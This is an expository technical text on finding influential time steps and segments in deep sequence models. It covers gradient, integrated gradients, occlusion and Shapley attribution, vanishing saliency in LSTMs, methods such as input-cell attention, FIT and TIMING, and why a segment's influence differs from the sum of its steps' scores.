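# Identifying influential subsequences in deep sequence models

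## Sequence models, attribution scores and influential segments

A sequence model takes an ordered input and produces an output. For example, it might take an electrocardiogram and produce a diagnosis, take a sentence from a review and judge whether the review is favourable, or take the record of a chess game and predict the next move. Deep sequence models are neural networks, which pass the input through layers of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are learned from examples. A trained network may have millions of weights, so inspecting them rarely explains why a patient's recording received a particular diagnosis. Attribution methods partly explain an individual output by giving each part of the input a score for how much it contributed. These explanations are called post-hoc because the methods analyse a trained model without changing it.

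Most of these methods score each time step separately, where a time step is one position in the input, such as a voltage reading, a word or a move. But the output often depends on a run of neighbouring steps. The QRS complex in an electrocardiogram is the sharp spike that accompanies the contraction of the heart's main chambers. It lasts around a tenth of a second, or about 50 time steps at 500 readings a second. A cardiologist judges the width and shape of the whole spike, which no single reading shows. In text, adding "not" to "worth the time" turns praise into a complaint, so the meaning depends on the whole phrase.

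Shickel and Rashidi (2020), in *Sequential Interpretability*, surveyed methods for explaining deep sequence models and found that nearly all the work on influential time steps considered each step in isolation. When a method did highlight a segment of the input, it was usually because several high-scoring steps happened to be adjacent.

An input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) has n time steps. Each xₜ may be one number, such as a voltage, or a list of numbers, such as a word's embedding, the few hundred numbers a network uses to represent the word. F(x) is one output of the model, for instance its score for the class "negative review". A model with several classes has several outputs, and an attribution concerns one of them.

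### How networks read a sequence

A recurrent neural network (RNN) takes the steps in order and keeps a running summary of what it has read so far, the hidden state h. At each step it combines the new input with the previous hidden state:

hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + V hₜ₋₁ + b)

The weights W, V and b are the same at every step, and tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. In a classifier, the output typically depends only on the last hidden state, so information from the first word has to persist through every later update. In a plain RNN, that information is often lost because each step rewrites the whole state.

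The long short-term memory network (LSTM), an RNN design from 1997, adds a second state with better retention, the cell state c:

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

Here gₜ is the candidate new content at step t, and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. The gates iₜ, fₜ and oₜ are lists of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recalculates at every step from xₜ and hₜ₋₁. The input gate iₜ sets how much of the new content enters the cell, the forget gate fₜ sets how much of the old content stays, and the output gate oₜ sets how much of the cell's content appears in the hidden state. *Optimizing and Contrasting Recurrent Neural Network Architectures* (2015) explains that the output gate lets a cell hold information that is irrelevant now but may matter later. *A Way out of the Odyssey* (2016) describes h as a fast state that adapts quickly to new input and c as a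 slow state that retains information for longer.

In the original LSTM design, the cell carried its old content forward in full. The forget gate was added later to let the network reset its own state. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, compared the standard design with eight variants, each with a single change, on speech, handwriting and music. Over about 5,400 training runs, no variant did significantly better than the standard design, and the forget gate and the tanh applied to the cell state were the most critical components.

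Writing out the cell equation from the first step, with an empty cell at the start, gives

cₙ = Σₜ (fₜ₊₁ ⊙ fₜ₊₂ ⊙ … ⊙ fₙ) ⊙ iₜ ⊙ gₜ

This sum has one term per time step, but the terms are not quite separate contributions from each step. The gates and the proposed content at step t depend on hₜ₋₁, and so on everything before it, so "worth" enters the cell differently after "not" than after "well". The later forget gates depend on later words. The long product of forget-gate values below 1 also suggests a difficulty called vanishing saliency, in which the scores of early steps shrink towards zero.

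Convolutional networks slide small filters along the sequence instead of keeping a running state. At each position, a filter computes one number from a fixed number of neighbouring steps, such as five. Each later layer applies its own filters to the previous layer's output. After three layers of width five, each value depends on 13 consecutive input steps, and designers can widen this range by leaving gaps between the steps a filter uses. A convolutional network therefore works on short runs of steps from the first layer, but the filter widths, rather than the data, determine their length.

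Transformers, the design behind current language models, drop both the running state and the fixed window. In each layer every position computes a weight for every other position (in a model that writes text, only for itself and the positions before it) and then takes the weighted sum of their contents:

hₜ = Σₛ αₜₛ vₛ

The weights αₜₛ are positive and add up to 1 for each t. They depend on how well a "query" computed at position t matches a "key" computed at position s. The vector vₛ represents the content at s. Because the sum covers every position, the first and last words of a page can affect each other in a single layer, whereas an RNN would have to carry information about the first word through hundreds of updates. The sum ignores order, so the network adds a code for each input's position to that input.

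The attention weights αₜₛ can be misleading as attribution scores, though many authors have used them that way. Shickel and Rashidi describe two problems reported in earlier experiments. The weights can be manipulated through small changes to the training objective, and they apply to hidden vectors, which already contain information from neighbouring words. A large weight on the position of "time" may therefore reflect information from "not worth".

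### Four ways to score a time step

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aₜ is the contribution of xₜ to the prediction relative to a baseline input x′. A word's contribution depends on what the network would have predicted without it, but most networks need a value in every position, so the baseline supplies one that represents the word's absence. A common baseline for images is all black, and for text, a vector of zeros can replace the word.

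Let x[S] be the input in which the steps in a set S keep their own values and all other steps take their baseline values. The table below gives the four basic recipes. Its last column applies each one to a toy model with two inputs, F = min(x₁, x₂), at the input (1, 3) with the baseline (0, 0).

| Recipe | Score of time step t | In words | Scores of x₁ and x₂ in the toy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂F(x)/∂xₜ | How fast the output changes when step t alone changes a little | 1 and 0 |
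| Integrated gradients | (xₜ − x′ₜ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xₜ dα | The average gradient on the straight line from baseline to input, times the distance step t covers | 1 and 0 |
| Occlusion | F(x) − F(x[all steps but t]) | The fall in the output when step t alone takes its baseline value | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley value | The mean, over all n! orders of the steps, of F(x[B and t]) − F(x[B]), where B is the set of steps before t in the order | The average change when step t joins the steps already present | ½ and ½ |

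The gradient takes the least compute, since one forward and one backward pass through the network give the scores of all steps. Saliency maps use its absolute value. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that this hides whether a part raised or lowered the output, so a common variant keeps the sign and multiplies the gradient by the input. Both versions miss an input's effect once the output has stopped changing with it. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), the output rises from 0 at the baseline x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays constant. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, and the only input gets a score of zero even though it raised the output from 0 to 1.

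Integrated gradients fix this by accumulating the gradient along the whole path from the baseline x′ to the input x. In the same example, they give x the full score of 1. Their scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that computing them takes 20 to 300 gradient calls.

Occlusion needs one run of the model per time step, plus one for the intact input. Its scores are easy to interpret because they measure real changes in the output, but they need not sum to the total change. In the toy model, the output rises by 1 while the occlusion scores sum to 2. Ancona and colleagues also show that the results depend heavily on how much is removed at once. When they covered parts of a photograph with grey squares, the scores concentrated on the main subject only for the larger squares. In a sequence, the corresponding choice is how many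 consecutive time steps to remove.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. It also satisfies completeness. It is hard to compute because the number of orders grows factorially with n, and even a single sampled order takes about n runs of the model.

In the toy model, integrated gradients credit only x₁, the smaller number and the one that limits the output, while the Shapley value splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective". Attribution methods also disagree outside toy models. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a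 score means little until one knows which assumptions produced it. They also warn against reading scores causally. A high score for the QRS complex means that the model's output depends on the spike, but it doesn't show whether the spike has anything to do with the patient's illness.

### Segments and scattered subsets

A segment [a, b] is the run of time steps a, a + 1, …, b, with 1 ≤ a ≤ b ≤ n. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) defines a phrase the same way, as the words from position q to position r. A scattered subset is any selection of time steps, adjacent or not, such as "not" and "time" without the two words between them, or every tenth reading of a heartbeat.

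Restricting the search to segments leaves far fewer candidates. A 40-word review has 40 × 41 / 2 = 820 segments, compared with about 1.1 trillion subsets. A small model can process all 820 in seconds. But a ten-second electrocardiogram with 500 readings a second has 12.5 million segments, so trying every segment soon takes a lot of computation when the start and length of the influential one are unknown.

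Papers use "subsequence" both for unbroken runs and for selections that may skip elements. The mathematical definition allows skipping. In work on time series, the word generally means an unbroken run, as with shapelets, which are short patterns whose presence distinguishes one class from another. Shickel and Rashidi's survey uses it both for stretches of intensive-care recordings and for the words that a learned list of zeros and ones selects from a review. A penalty during training favours short, contiguous phrases in the review but does not guarantee that the selected words will be adjacent.

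### Three meanings of "influential"

Influence here means the effect of parts of the input on the output. *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models* (Jain, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) instead measures the effect of training examples, by tracing a prediction back to labelled segments of the training data. Even in the sense used here, the word covers three different claims. Let S be the steps of a segment and R all the remaining steps.

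- The segment is necessary if the output changes when it goes: F(x) − F(x[R]) is large.
- It is sufficient if the output survives when everything else goes: F(x[S]) is close to F(x).
- It contributes much on average if F(x[C and S]) − F(x[C]) is large in the mean over many contexts C, where a context is any selection of steps from R.

The formulas are related. When C = R, the full context, the difference in the last line is the test of necessity. When C is empty, the difference becomes F(x[S]) − F(x′), the effect of the segment alone, which is the test of sufficiency. A Shapley value averages the difference over these two contexts and all those in between. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) credits earlier work with a similar observation, that each term in the Shapley sum measures how sufficient a part is when added to one particular subset.

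The three scores can differ widely. Suppose a flat has two smoke alarms, each loud enough to wake the family. If one is removed, the other still wakes them, so the removed alarm was not necessary and scores 0. It would also wake them on its own, so it is sufficient and scores 1. Its average score is ½, because it makes a difference only when the other alarm is missing, which is half the time. If a bank box opens only with two keys, each key is necessary and scores 1, but it is not sufficient and scores 0. Its average is also ½, so the average alone does not distinguish the two cases.

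Sequences often contain several segments that are each sufficient for a model's prediction. Suppose a recording holds twelve heartbeats, all with an abnormally wide QRS complex, and a classifier reports a fault as soon as it detects one. Occluding one complex at a time does not change the output, so all twelve receive a score of zero, although together they are the whole reason for the diagnosis. The Shapley value gives each a twelfth of the credit. In a review whose only complaint is "not worth the time", the word "not" is more like a necessary segment than a sufficient one. Removing it turns the phrase into praise, but by itself it hardly indicates what the reviewer disliked.

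*Interpreting Interpretations* (2020) reports that when a trained image classifier was given a photograph of an English springer, the dog's body was necessary for the classifier's answer and the head was sufficient. The model might not have recognised a dog at all from the body alone. Which part of the dog counts as "the important region" therefore depends on whether the test is for necessity or sufficiency.

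Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, sort 26 explanation methods partly along these lines. They classify each method by how it removes a part of the input, which model behaviour it then measures, and how it summarises the result. Occlusion removes one part from the full input, some other methods add a single part to an otherwise empty input, SHAP and its relatives compute Shapley values, and others search for a small subset that preserves the prediction. Much of the apparent variety in the field thus comes from interchangeable choices, though the choice of summary also determines which of the three claims a score can support.

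In logic, necessity and sufficiency are all-or-nothing. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) gives the examples that air is necessary for human life and that being a mammal is sufficient for having a spine. A network's output varies by degree, so researchers measure necessity and sufficiency with numbers. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) discusses a probabilistic version, in which the sufficiency of x for y is the probability of y given x, and its necessity is the probability of x given y. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) instead measures necessity by how often changing one feature alone can flip the prediction, and sufficiency by how far holding that feature fixed prevents changes to other features from flipping it. Holding a segment fixed while the rest varies differs from blanking out the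 rest, and a segment may be sufficient by one test but not the other.

These scores also depend on what replaces the removed segment. Sarpong and Commey list the common choices: zeros, the average over the data, a random sample from the training set, or a purpose-made reference, such as a paraphrase of the sentence. For integrated gradients on reviews, Murdoch and colleagues chose a row of full stops after extended experimentation and advice from the method's inventors. In a heartbeat recording, a flat line is the obvious replacement but a poor one, because erasing the QRS complex leaves a missing beat, which is itself an abnormality. A classifier may well respond to the pause, and the change in its output is then weak evidence of how much the QRS complex mattered.

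## How attribution methods score single time steps

In a recurrent network, gradient-based saliency can vanish for early time steps, making a segment near the start of a recording look unimportant even if it determined the output. To address this, some researchers redesigned the network, and others replaced the gradient with a different score.

### Why the gradient fades

In a plain RNN, the input xₜ reaches the output only through the hidden states hₜ, hₜ₊₁, …, hₙ. By the chain rule, its gradient is a product with one factor for each later step:

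∂F/∂xₜ = ∂F/∂hₙ · ∂hₙ/∂hₙ₋₁ · … · ∂hₜ₊₁/∂hₜ · ∂hₜ/∂xₜ

If the hidden state is a single number, each middle factor equals V(1 − hₖ²), where V is the weight on the previous state. With V = 0.8, each factor is at most 0.8, so the product of 50 factors is at most about 0.000014.

The cell state of an LSTM gives xₜ a second route to the output. Each update multiplies the old content of the cell by the forget gate, so a small change in that content shrinks by the same factor. For a cell with a single entry, the gradient along this route is

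∂F/∂xₜ ≈ ∂F/∂hₙ · oₙ(1 − tanh²(cₙ)) · fₜ₊₁ fₜ₊₂ … fₙ · ∂cₜ/∂xₜ

Only the product of forget gates gains factors as an input gets further from the end of the sequence. A gate of 0.9 keeps 90% of the cell's content at each step, so an input 50 steps before the end gets about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰) of the score it would get at the end. A gate of 0.99 leaves 61% after 50 steps. But a ten-second electrocardiogram has 5,000 readings, and over that distance even a gate of 0.999 leaves less than 1%.

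The formula is approximate because xₜ also affects the later gates through the hidden state. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) drops the terms for this effect. Each term contains a weight matrix, and repeated multiplication shrinks the matrix toward zero if its largest eigenvalue is below 1, but a trained network need not meet that condition. The paper's derivation also repeats the factor o(1 − tanh²(c)) at every step, although content that stays in the cell passes through it only once, at the end. The repetition exaggerates how much the gradient shrinks, but the dependence on the forget gates is correct.

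A small gradient can be accurate. If the forget gates have erased the start of a recording, the start has little effect on the output and should get a low score. A low score is misleading when the network has kept the information in a form that small changes can't disturb. For example, an early spike might switch a cell on, and the network might then refresh that cell at every later step. Raising or lowering the spike slightly would barely change the output, so its gradient would be near zero, but removing the spike would leave the cell off and change the output. Integrated gradients were designed to handle this problem, which is called saturation.

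### Input-cell attention

Ismail and colleagues shortened the route from early inputs to the output. In an ordinary LSTM, the cell reads one input at a time. Their version, input-cell attention, lets it read a mixture of everything so far:

1. At step t, the network collects the inputs x₁ to xₜ in a matrix Xₜ, with one row per step.
2. A small two-layer network computes r sets of weights, Aₜ = softmax(W₂ tanh(W₁ Xₜᵀ)). The softmax makes the weights in each set positive and makes them add up to 1 over the t steps.
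3. Each set of weights gives one weighted sum of the inputs. Together the r sums form the matrix Mₜ = Aₜ Xₜ.
4. The LSTM cell reads Mₜ in place of xₜ and then updates its gates and states as usual.

In the experiments, the researchers averaged the r sums into one, which kept the cell's input at its original size. At the last step, Mₙ contains a share of every input, so x₁ can affect the output through a single cell update, without passing through n − 1 forget gates.

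The remedy has two drawbacks. It changes the architecture, so the scores explain a newly trained network, not the one a hospital may already be using. It also computes weights over all previous inputs at every step, or about 12.5 million weights in each of the r sets for a recording of 5,000 readings.

To test the method, Ismail and colleagues generated series with 100 variables recorded at each of 100 time steps. They filled each series with random noise, then added 1 to the values in a box of time steps and variables for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. A network could therefore tell the classes apart only by using the box. The table shows how closely the saliency map matches the series, measured by weighted Jaccard similarity, with the network's accuracy in brackets. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

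| Network | Box in steps 0–30 | Box in steps 30–70 | Box in steps 70–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.000 (53.4%) | 0.000 (98.6%) | 0.019 (100%) |
| LSTM reading in both directions | 0.000 (50.7%) | 0.000 (53.2%) | 0.013 (100%) |
| LSTM with attention over its hidden states | 0.048 (100%) | 0.048 (100%) | 0.045 (100%) |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.103 (100%) | 0.124 (100%) | 0.110 (100%) |

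The plain LSTM's saliency score of zero for the early box is weak evidence that saliency misses time steps the network uses. With 53.4% accuracy, the network had barely learned to use the box, so a map that leaves it blank may be correct. The middle box provides much better evidence, because the LSTM classified 98.6% of those series correctly, which it could not have done without the box, and its saliency still scored 0.000.

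Forget gates may be only part of the explanation. Ismail and colleagues also tested an LSTM with max pooling, which passes on the highest value each entry of the hidden state reaches across all steps. Pooling gives every step a short route to the output. This network reached 99.9% accuracy on the early box, but its saliency scored only 0.002.

The similarity measure is questionable. It divides Σ min(|xᵢ|, Rᵢ) by Σ max(|xᵢ|, Rᵢ), where xᵢ is one reading and Rᵢ is its saliency, so it compares the saliency map with the size of the inputs rather than with the box. Noise outside the box also counts, and even a perfect map of the box would score below 1. A second measure in the same experiments does use the box, giving a perfect map 0 and a blank map 1. For the middle box, the plain LSTM scored 1.003 and input-cell attention scored 0.891, so input-cell attention did better than a blank map but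 was still far from a perfect one.

A test on brain scans gives stronger evidence that the LSTM's saliency misrepresented which inputs the LSTM relied on. Volunteers performed a task in the scanner and then rested, and networks had to identify the task from the recording. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so that period held no useful information. Yet more than 70% of the top tenth of readings by the LSTM's saliency came from the rest period, and removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by only 2%. Removing the readings ranked highest by the network with input-cell attention lowered the plain LSTM's accuracy by 6%, which shows that the LSTM had been relying on earlier readings that its own saliency missed.

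### Which step, or which variable?

A year later, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, asked whether the problem was specific to LSTMs and plain gradients. They tested ten attribution methods on each of four networks: an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a transformer and a temporal convolutional network (a convolutional network designed for long series). The methods included the gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion, sampled Shapley values and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the input. The researchers used random scores as a control.

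The 70 synthetic data sets varied the size and position of the informative box and the kind of noise around it. Ismail and colleagues reported results only for networks with more than 95% accuracy, which removes the doubt about the early box in the 2019 experiments. They also replaced masked readings with new draws from the process that generated the series, so the network never received an input unlike its training data, as it might have if they had used zeros.

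No attribution method was consistently best, and the choice of network affected the results more than the choice of method. For the LSTM, masking the highest-scoring readings hurt accuracy about as much as masking random ones. Across the benchmark, the methods often found the right time steps but not the right variables within them. If one variable had a high score at a time step, nearly all the others at that step did too, whatever their values.

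Ismail and colleagues concluded that the maps conflate importance over time with importance across variables. They supported this by giving networks the same data in different shapes. An image of a handwritten digit has 28 × 28 pixels, and a temporal convolutional network can process it as 784 steps of one variable, 392 steps of two variables or 28 steps of 28 variables. The maps were clear for one variable and hard to read for two or 28. An ordinary image network, which treats time and variables alike as image dimensions, also produced clear maps. The researchers left the mathematical cause as an open question.

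For someone looking for an influential segment, this is partly good news, since the steps matter more than the variables. It also suggests a repair. Temporal saliency rescaling, which the same researchers proposed, scores steps and variables separately and can use any attribution method R:

1. For each time step, set all its variables to zero, recompute the whole attribution map, and add up the absolute changes in the map. The sum is the step's time score.
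2. For each step whose time score exceeds a threshold, set one variable at a time to zero and add up the changes in the map in the same way. The sum is the variable's score.

The final score of a reading is the product of the two. Rescaling improved the plain gradient's maps on a temporal convolutional network. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map, rose from 0.331 to 0.399 when the box stayed in the middle and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved from series to series. Most other methods also improved, but SmoothGrad did not, possibly because its own noise changes the map from one run to the next.

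These gains are modest for a large increase in computation. For a series of 50 steps and 50 variables, the first stage needs 50 new maps, and the second needs another 250 if a tenth of the steps pass the threshold. The method also measures how masking a step changes the map, not the output. If the gradient is near zero everywhere because the network is saturated, masking a step may barely alter the map, which leaves little information for rescaling to use.

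### Scoring a step by how far it moves the prediction

Some models make a new prediction at every step, such as an hourly estimate of a patient's risk of dying. The change from one prediction to the next then directly measures how much the latest readings mattered. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, built a score called FIT (Feature Importance in Time) on this idea.

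FIT uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let pₜ be the model's prediction after step t, and let pₜ(S) be its prediction when, of all the readings at step t, it has only those of the variables in S. The score of those readings is

I(S, t) = KL(pₜ ‖ pₜ₋₁) − KL(pₜ ‖ pₜ(S))

The first term is the total shift in the prediction at step t. The second is the part of the shift left unexplained when only S is known. Suppose a model puts the risk of death at 10%, and new lactate and blood pressure readings raise it to 60%. The total shift is 0.75. If the lactate reading alone would have raised the risk to 50%, it leaves 0.02 unexplained and scores 0.73. If the blood pressure reading alone would have raised it to 15%, it leaves 0.53 unexplained and scores 0.22. A reading that moves the prediction the wrong way gets a negative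 score.

To find the prediction with lactate alone, FIT replaces the blood pressure with plausible values. A separate network, trained on the same kind of series, samples these values given the patient's history and the new lactate reading. FIT runs the model with each sampled value and averages the predictions. This avoids implausible replacements, but the scores depend on how well that network has learned the data.

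If the series has only one variable, there are no other variables to fill in, so the second term is zero and the score is the distance between successive predictions. FIT's main limitation is that it credits a step only for the change that occurs when the step arrives. If a model's prediction for a review stays neutral at "not" and drops at "worth", FIT credits the drop to "worth", even though it depended on both words. Tonekaboni and colleagues left delayed effects out of scope. A later method, WinIT, extends the idea to windows of steps.

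In one simulation used to test FIT, the series switched between two hidden states, and a different variable determined the label in each. FIT identified the important readings with an area under the ROC curve of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Integrated gradients reached 0.57. The gradient methods gave the right variable high scores for as long as the state lasted, but the test counted only the moment of the switch as important. Those scores are defensible, since the label depended on that variable throughout the state. FIT did better largely because it defines importance the same way the test does.

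The results on intensive-care records were mixed. Tonekaboni and colleagues removed the 50 highest-scoring readings from each patient's series and measured how much worse the model became at ranking patients by risk. For predicting death, removing FIT's choices lowered the area under the ROC curve by 0.133, compared with 0.056 for integrated gradients. For predicting treatments such as ventilation, FIT's choices lowered it by 0.050, compared with 0.068 for integrated gradients. For the mortality test, the researchers selected patients whose predicted risk changed sharply during their stay, which suits FIT because it looks for changes.

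### What attention weights show

The network already computes attention weights, so using them as step scores requires no extra computation. The weights show how a layer mixes information from different positions, but not what the network does with that information afterwards.

Suppose the output is w · h, where h = Σₛ αₛvₛ is the attention-weighted sum of the contents vₛ. Position s then adds αₛ(w · vₛ) to the output. A position with a weight of 0.6 adds nothing if w · vₛ = 0, while one with a weight of 0.1 adds 0.5 if w · vₛ = 5, so ranking these positions by attention would put them in the wrong order. The score αₛ(w · vₛ) measures the contribution of a hidden vector, not of a single input step. Most networks also apply further layers after h, so their output is not simply w · h.

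Shickel and Rashidi describe an experiment in which researchers stopped a network from attending to the crucial words of a sentence, and its accuracy did not drop. The network could still get information about those words from the hidden vectors of neighbouring words. Low attention on a word is therefore poor evidence that the word had no influence.

Designers can make attention more informative by restricting how a model processes information before and after weighting it. RETAIN, a model for medical records, keeps separate attention weights for time steps and variables so that each reading's contribution to the prediction is precisely defined. But in Tonekaboni and colleagues' simulations, its importance scores did no better than chance on two data sets. On a third, where a spike in one variable switched the label, they reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.249, while every other method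 exceeded 0.92. These results aren't fully comparable, because RETAIN explains its own predictions and the other methods explained those of a separate network.

### Integrated gradients for time series

More recent work has returned to integrated gradients. In *TIMING*, Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) argue that common tests underrated the method because they removed all the high-scoring readings at once. If one reading raises the predicted risk by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, removing both leaves the prediction unchanged, so neither appears to matter. A method that picks out only readings with effects in the same direction scores better on these tests, even if those effects are small.

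Their alternative, cumulative prediction difference, removes the readings one at a time in order of absolute score and adds up the absolute changes in the prediction. In the example, the two readings now contribute 0.6 instead of 0. On predictions of death in intensive care, integrated gradients, a general method then eight years old, did better by this measure than the newer methods made specifically for time series. With the top 50 readings removed, it scored 0.342, while the best of those existing methods scored 0.204 and FIT scored 0.015.

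Jang and colleagues also identify a weakness in applying integrated gradients to time series. With a baseline of zeros, the path from baseline to input scales all the readings together. Halfway along the path, for example, every beat in a heartbeat recording has half its original height but the same shape and rhythm. The gradients are therefore never computed on a series with one part present and another missing. Many of the scaled recordings may also be unlike anything in the training data.

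TIMING changes the path. It draws random segments of the series to decide which readings to scale and which to leave at their true values. If M is 1 for the readings to scale and 0 for the rest, the points on the path are

z(α) = (1 − M) ⊙ x + α(M ⊙ x), with α running from 0 to 1

A reading's score is its value times the gradient averaged over the path and over many choices of M, counting only the choices that scale that reading. Jang and colleagues draw a new M at each point of a single path, so the method takes about 0.04 seconds per patient, close to the time for ordinary integrated gradients.

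The toy model from the first section, F = min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), shows the effect. Ordinary integrated gradients give x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. TIMING instead uses a coin toss for each input to decide whether it keeps its true value. If x₁ stays at 1 while x₂ rises from 0 to 3, the output rises until x₂ reaches 1, so x₂ scores 1. If both inputs rise together, x₂ scores 0. Its average is therefore ½, while x₁ scores 1 whether x₂ is fixed or rising. The new path gives x₂ some credit, but the scores add up to 1½ although the output rose by only 1. TIMING gives up completeness in order to test each reading in more contexts.

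TIMING's measured improvement over integrated gradients is uneven. On the mortality data, TIMING scored 0.366 against 0.342 when zeros replaced the removed readings, with standard errors of about 0.02. When averages replaced them, the scores were 0.177 and 0.172, a negligible difference. A version that chose single readings at random instead of segments reached 0.354, so the evidence for segments on this data set is weak. The gains were much larger on some other data sets, including boiler recordings, where the score rose from 0.752 to 1.578.

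The ranking of methods also depends on the test. In a simulation with known important readings, Jang and colleagues found that TIMING recovered fewer of them than two methods that learn masks, although it scored higher on their own measure. They acknowledge that a method could inflate its score on that measure by alternating readings with positive and negative effects. Neither kind of test settles which method explains the network best, since a network may not use every reading that the simulation made informative.

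Gradients in general can also reflect a dependence that never affects the output on real data. Suppose two sensors always show the same value, and a model adds five times the difference between them to its output. That term is always zero on real data, but it still contributes to each sensor's gradient, because the gradient describes what would happen if one sensor changed alone. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) reports that plain saliency, integrated gradients, a temporal variant of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad all gave a nonzero score to a variable that had no direct effect on the model's output for any data that could occur. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose. An engineer worried about a faulty sensor would want to know about the hidden dependence, but a doctor asking why a particular patient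 received a diagnosis would find the score misleading.

TIMING uses segments to compute its scores but still returns one score per reading. *TimeSliver* (2026), which describes a classifier with built-in attribution, likewise defines an explanation as a set of positive and negative scores for individual time points. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) criticises this format. Integrated gradients score each combination of time step and variable independently, and temporal saliency rescaling produces a flat map that doesn't mark where an influential stretch begins or ends.

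## Why a segment's influence is not the sum of its steps

When a map gives each time step a score, the simplest way to score a segment is to add up the scores inside it. This works if each step affects the output independently. But networks combine steps, so the sum can be far from the segment's actual influence, even for inputs of only two or three steps.

### Redundancy, conjunction and negation

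Suppose a classifier reports a fault if it detects either of two abnormal heartbeats, so F = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂). Each beat is one step, and xᵢ is 1 when beat i is present and 0 when the baseline replaces it. If both beats are present, removing one leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives each beat a score of 0. Removing both lowers the output to 0, so their joint effect is 1 even though their individual effects add up to 0.

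Suppose a security model raises an alert only after three events in a row: a failed login, a password reset and a large download. Its output is F = x₁x₂x₃, where xᵢ is 1 if event i is present and 0 if it is removed. Removing any one event cancels the alert, so each event scores 1 and the scores sum to 3. Removing all three together still lowers the output by 1, because there is only one alert to cancel.

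Negation can even cause a word to be given the wrong sign. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) uses the phrase "not interesting" as an example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a review scores 0 without either word, 1 with "interesting" alone, −0.2 with "not" alone and −1 with both. Removing "interesting" from the full phrase raises the score from −1 to −0.2, so occlusion gives this positive word a negative score.

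| Case | Effect of removing each step alone | Sum | Effect of removing all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two heartbeats is enough | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The alert needs all three events | 1, 1 and 1 | 3 | 1 |
| "not interesting" | −2 and −0.8 | −2.8 | −1 |

For two steps, the sum exceeds the joint effect by exactly

F(both) − F(only the first) − F(only the second) + F(neither)

This quantity is the interaction between the steps. It is −1 for the heartbeats, −1.8 for "not interesting" and 0 for two steps with separate effects.

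Better scoring of single steps cannot, in general, make the scores add up to the influence of every subset of steps. Ten steps have 1,023 non-empty subsets, each with its own effect, and only ten scores can be adjusted to match them. Ancona and colleagues asked when the scores in a subset add up to the change in output from removing that subset. Occlusion meets this condition for single steps, and integrated gradients meets it for the whole input. The methods they compared meet it for subsets of every size only if the model behaves linearly.

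### Treating a segment as one player

Shapley values avoid the errors in the table by giving each heartbeat ½ and each event ⅓, so both sets of scores add up to 1. Completeness guarantees these totals because the steps in each example make up the whole input. When a segment is only part of the input, completeness does not guarantee that its steps' scores add up to the segment's influence.

Take the first two of the three events. In a random order, an event changes the output only if it comes last, which happens a third of the time. The two Shapley values therefore sum to ⅔. But if the two events join the input together, as one player, there are only two possible orders, and the pair comes last in one of them. Its score is ½. With S for the steps of the segment and R for all the others, the general formula for two players, which Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, work through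 for a group of two inputs and a third input, is

½ [F(x[S]) − F(x′)] + ½ [F(x) − F(x[R])]

This is the average of the tests for sufficiency and necessity. The same two events can thus receive five different scores:

| Method | Score of the first two events |
|---|---|
| Effect of the pair on an otherwise empty input | 0 |
| Shapley value of the pair as one player | ½ |
| Sum of the two Shapley values | ⅔ |
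| Effect of removing the pair | 1 |
| Sum of the effects of removing each event | 2 |

*How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) uses the score in the top row. This score is 0 for a group if the model's output does not depend on it, and nonzero if the group accounts for the entire difference between an input and its baseline. These are modest requirements, and more than one method meets them.

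Stronger axioms do single out one score, but different sets of axioms lead to different scores. Shapley proved in 1953 that his value is the only one that satisfies four conditions, a result Sarpong and Commey restate. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) extends the proof to groups. For a fixed division of the input into groups, the only score that meets the conditions is the Shapley value with each group treated as a player. The conditions are that the scores add up to the total, a group with no effect gets 0, interchangeable groups get equal scores, and the scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of those models' scores.

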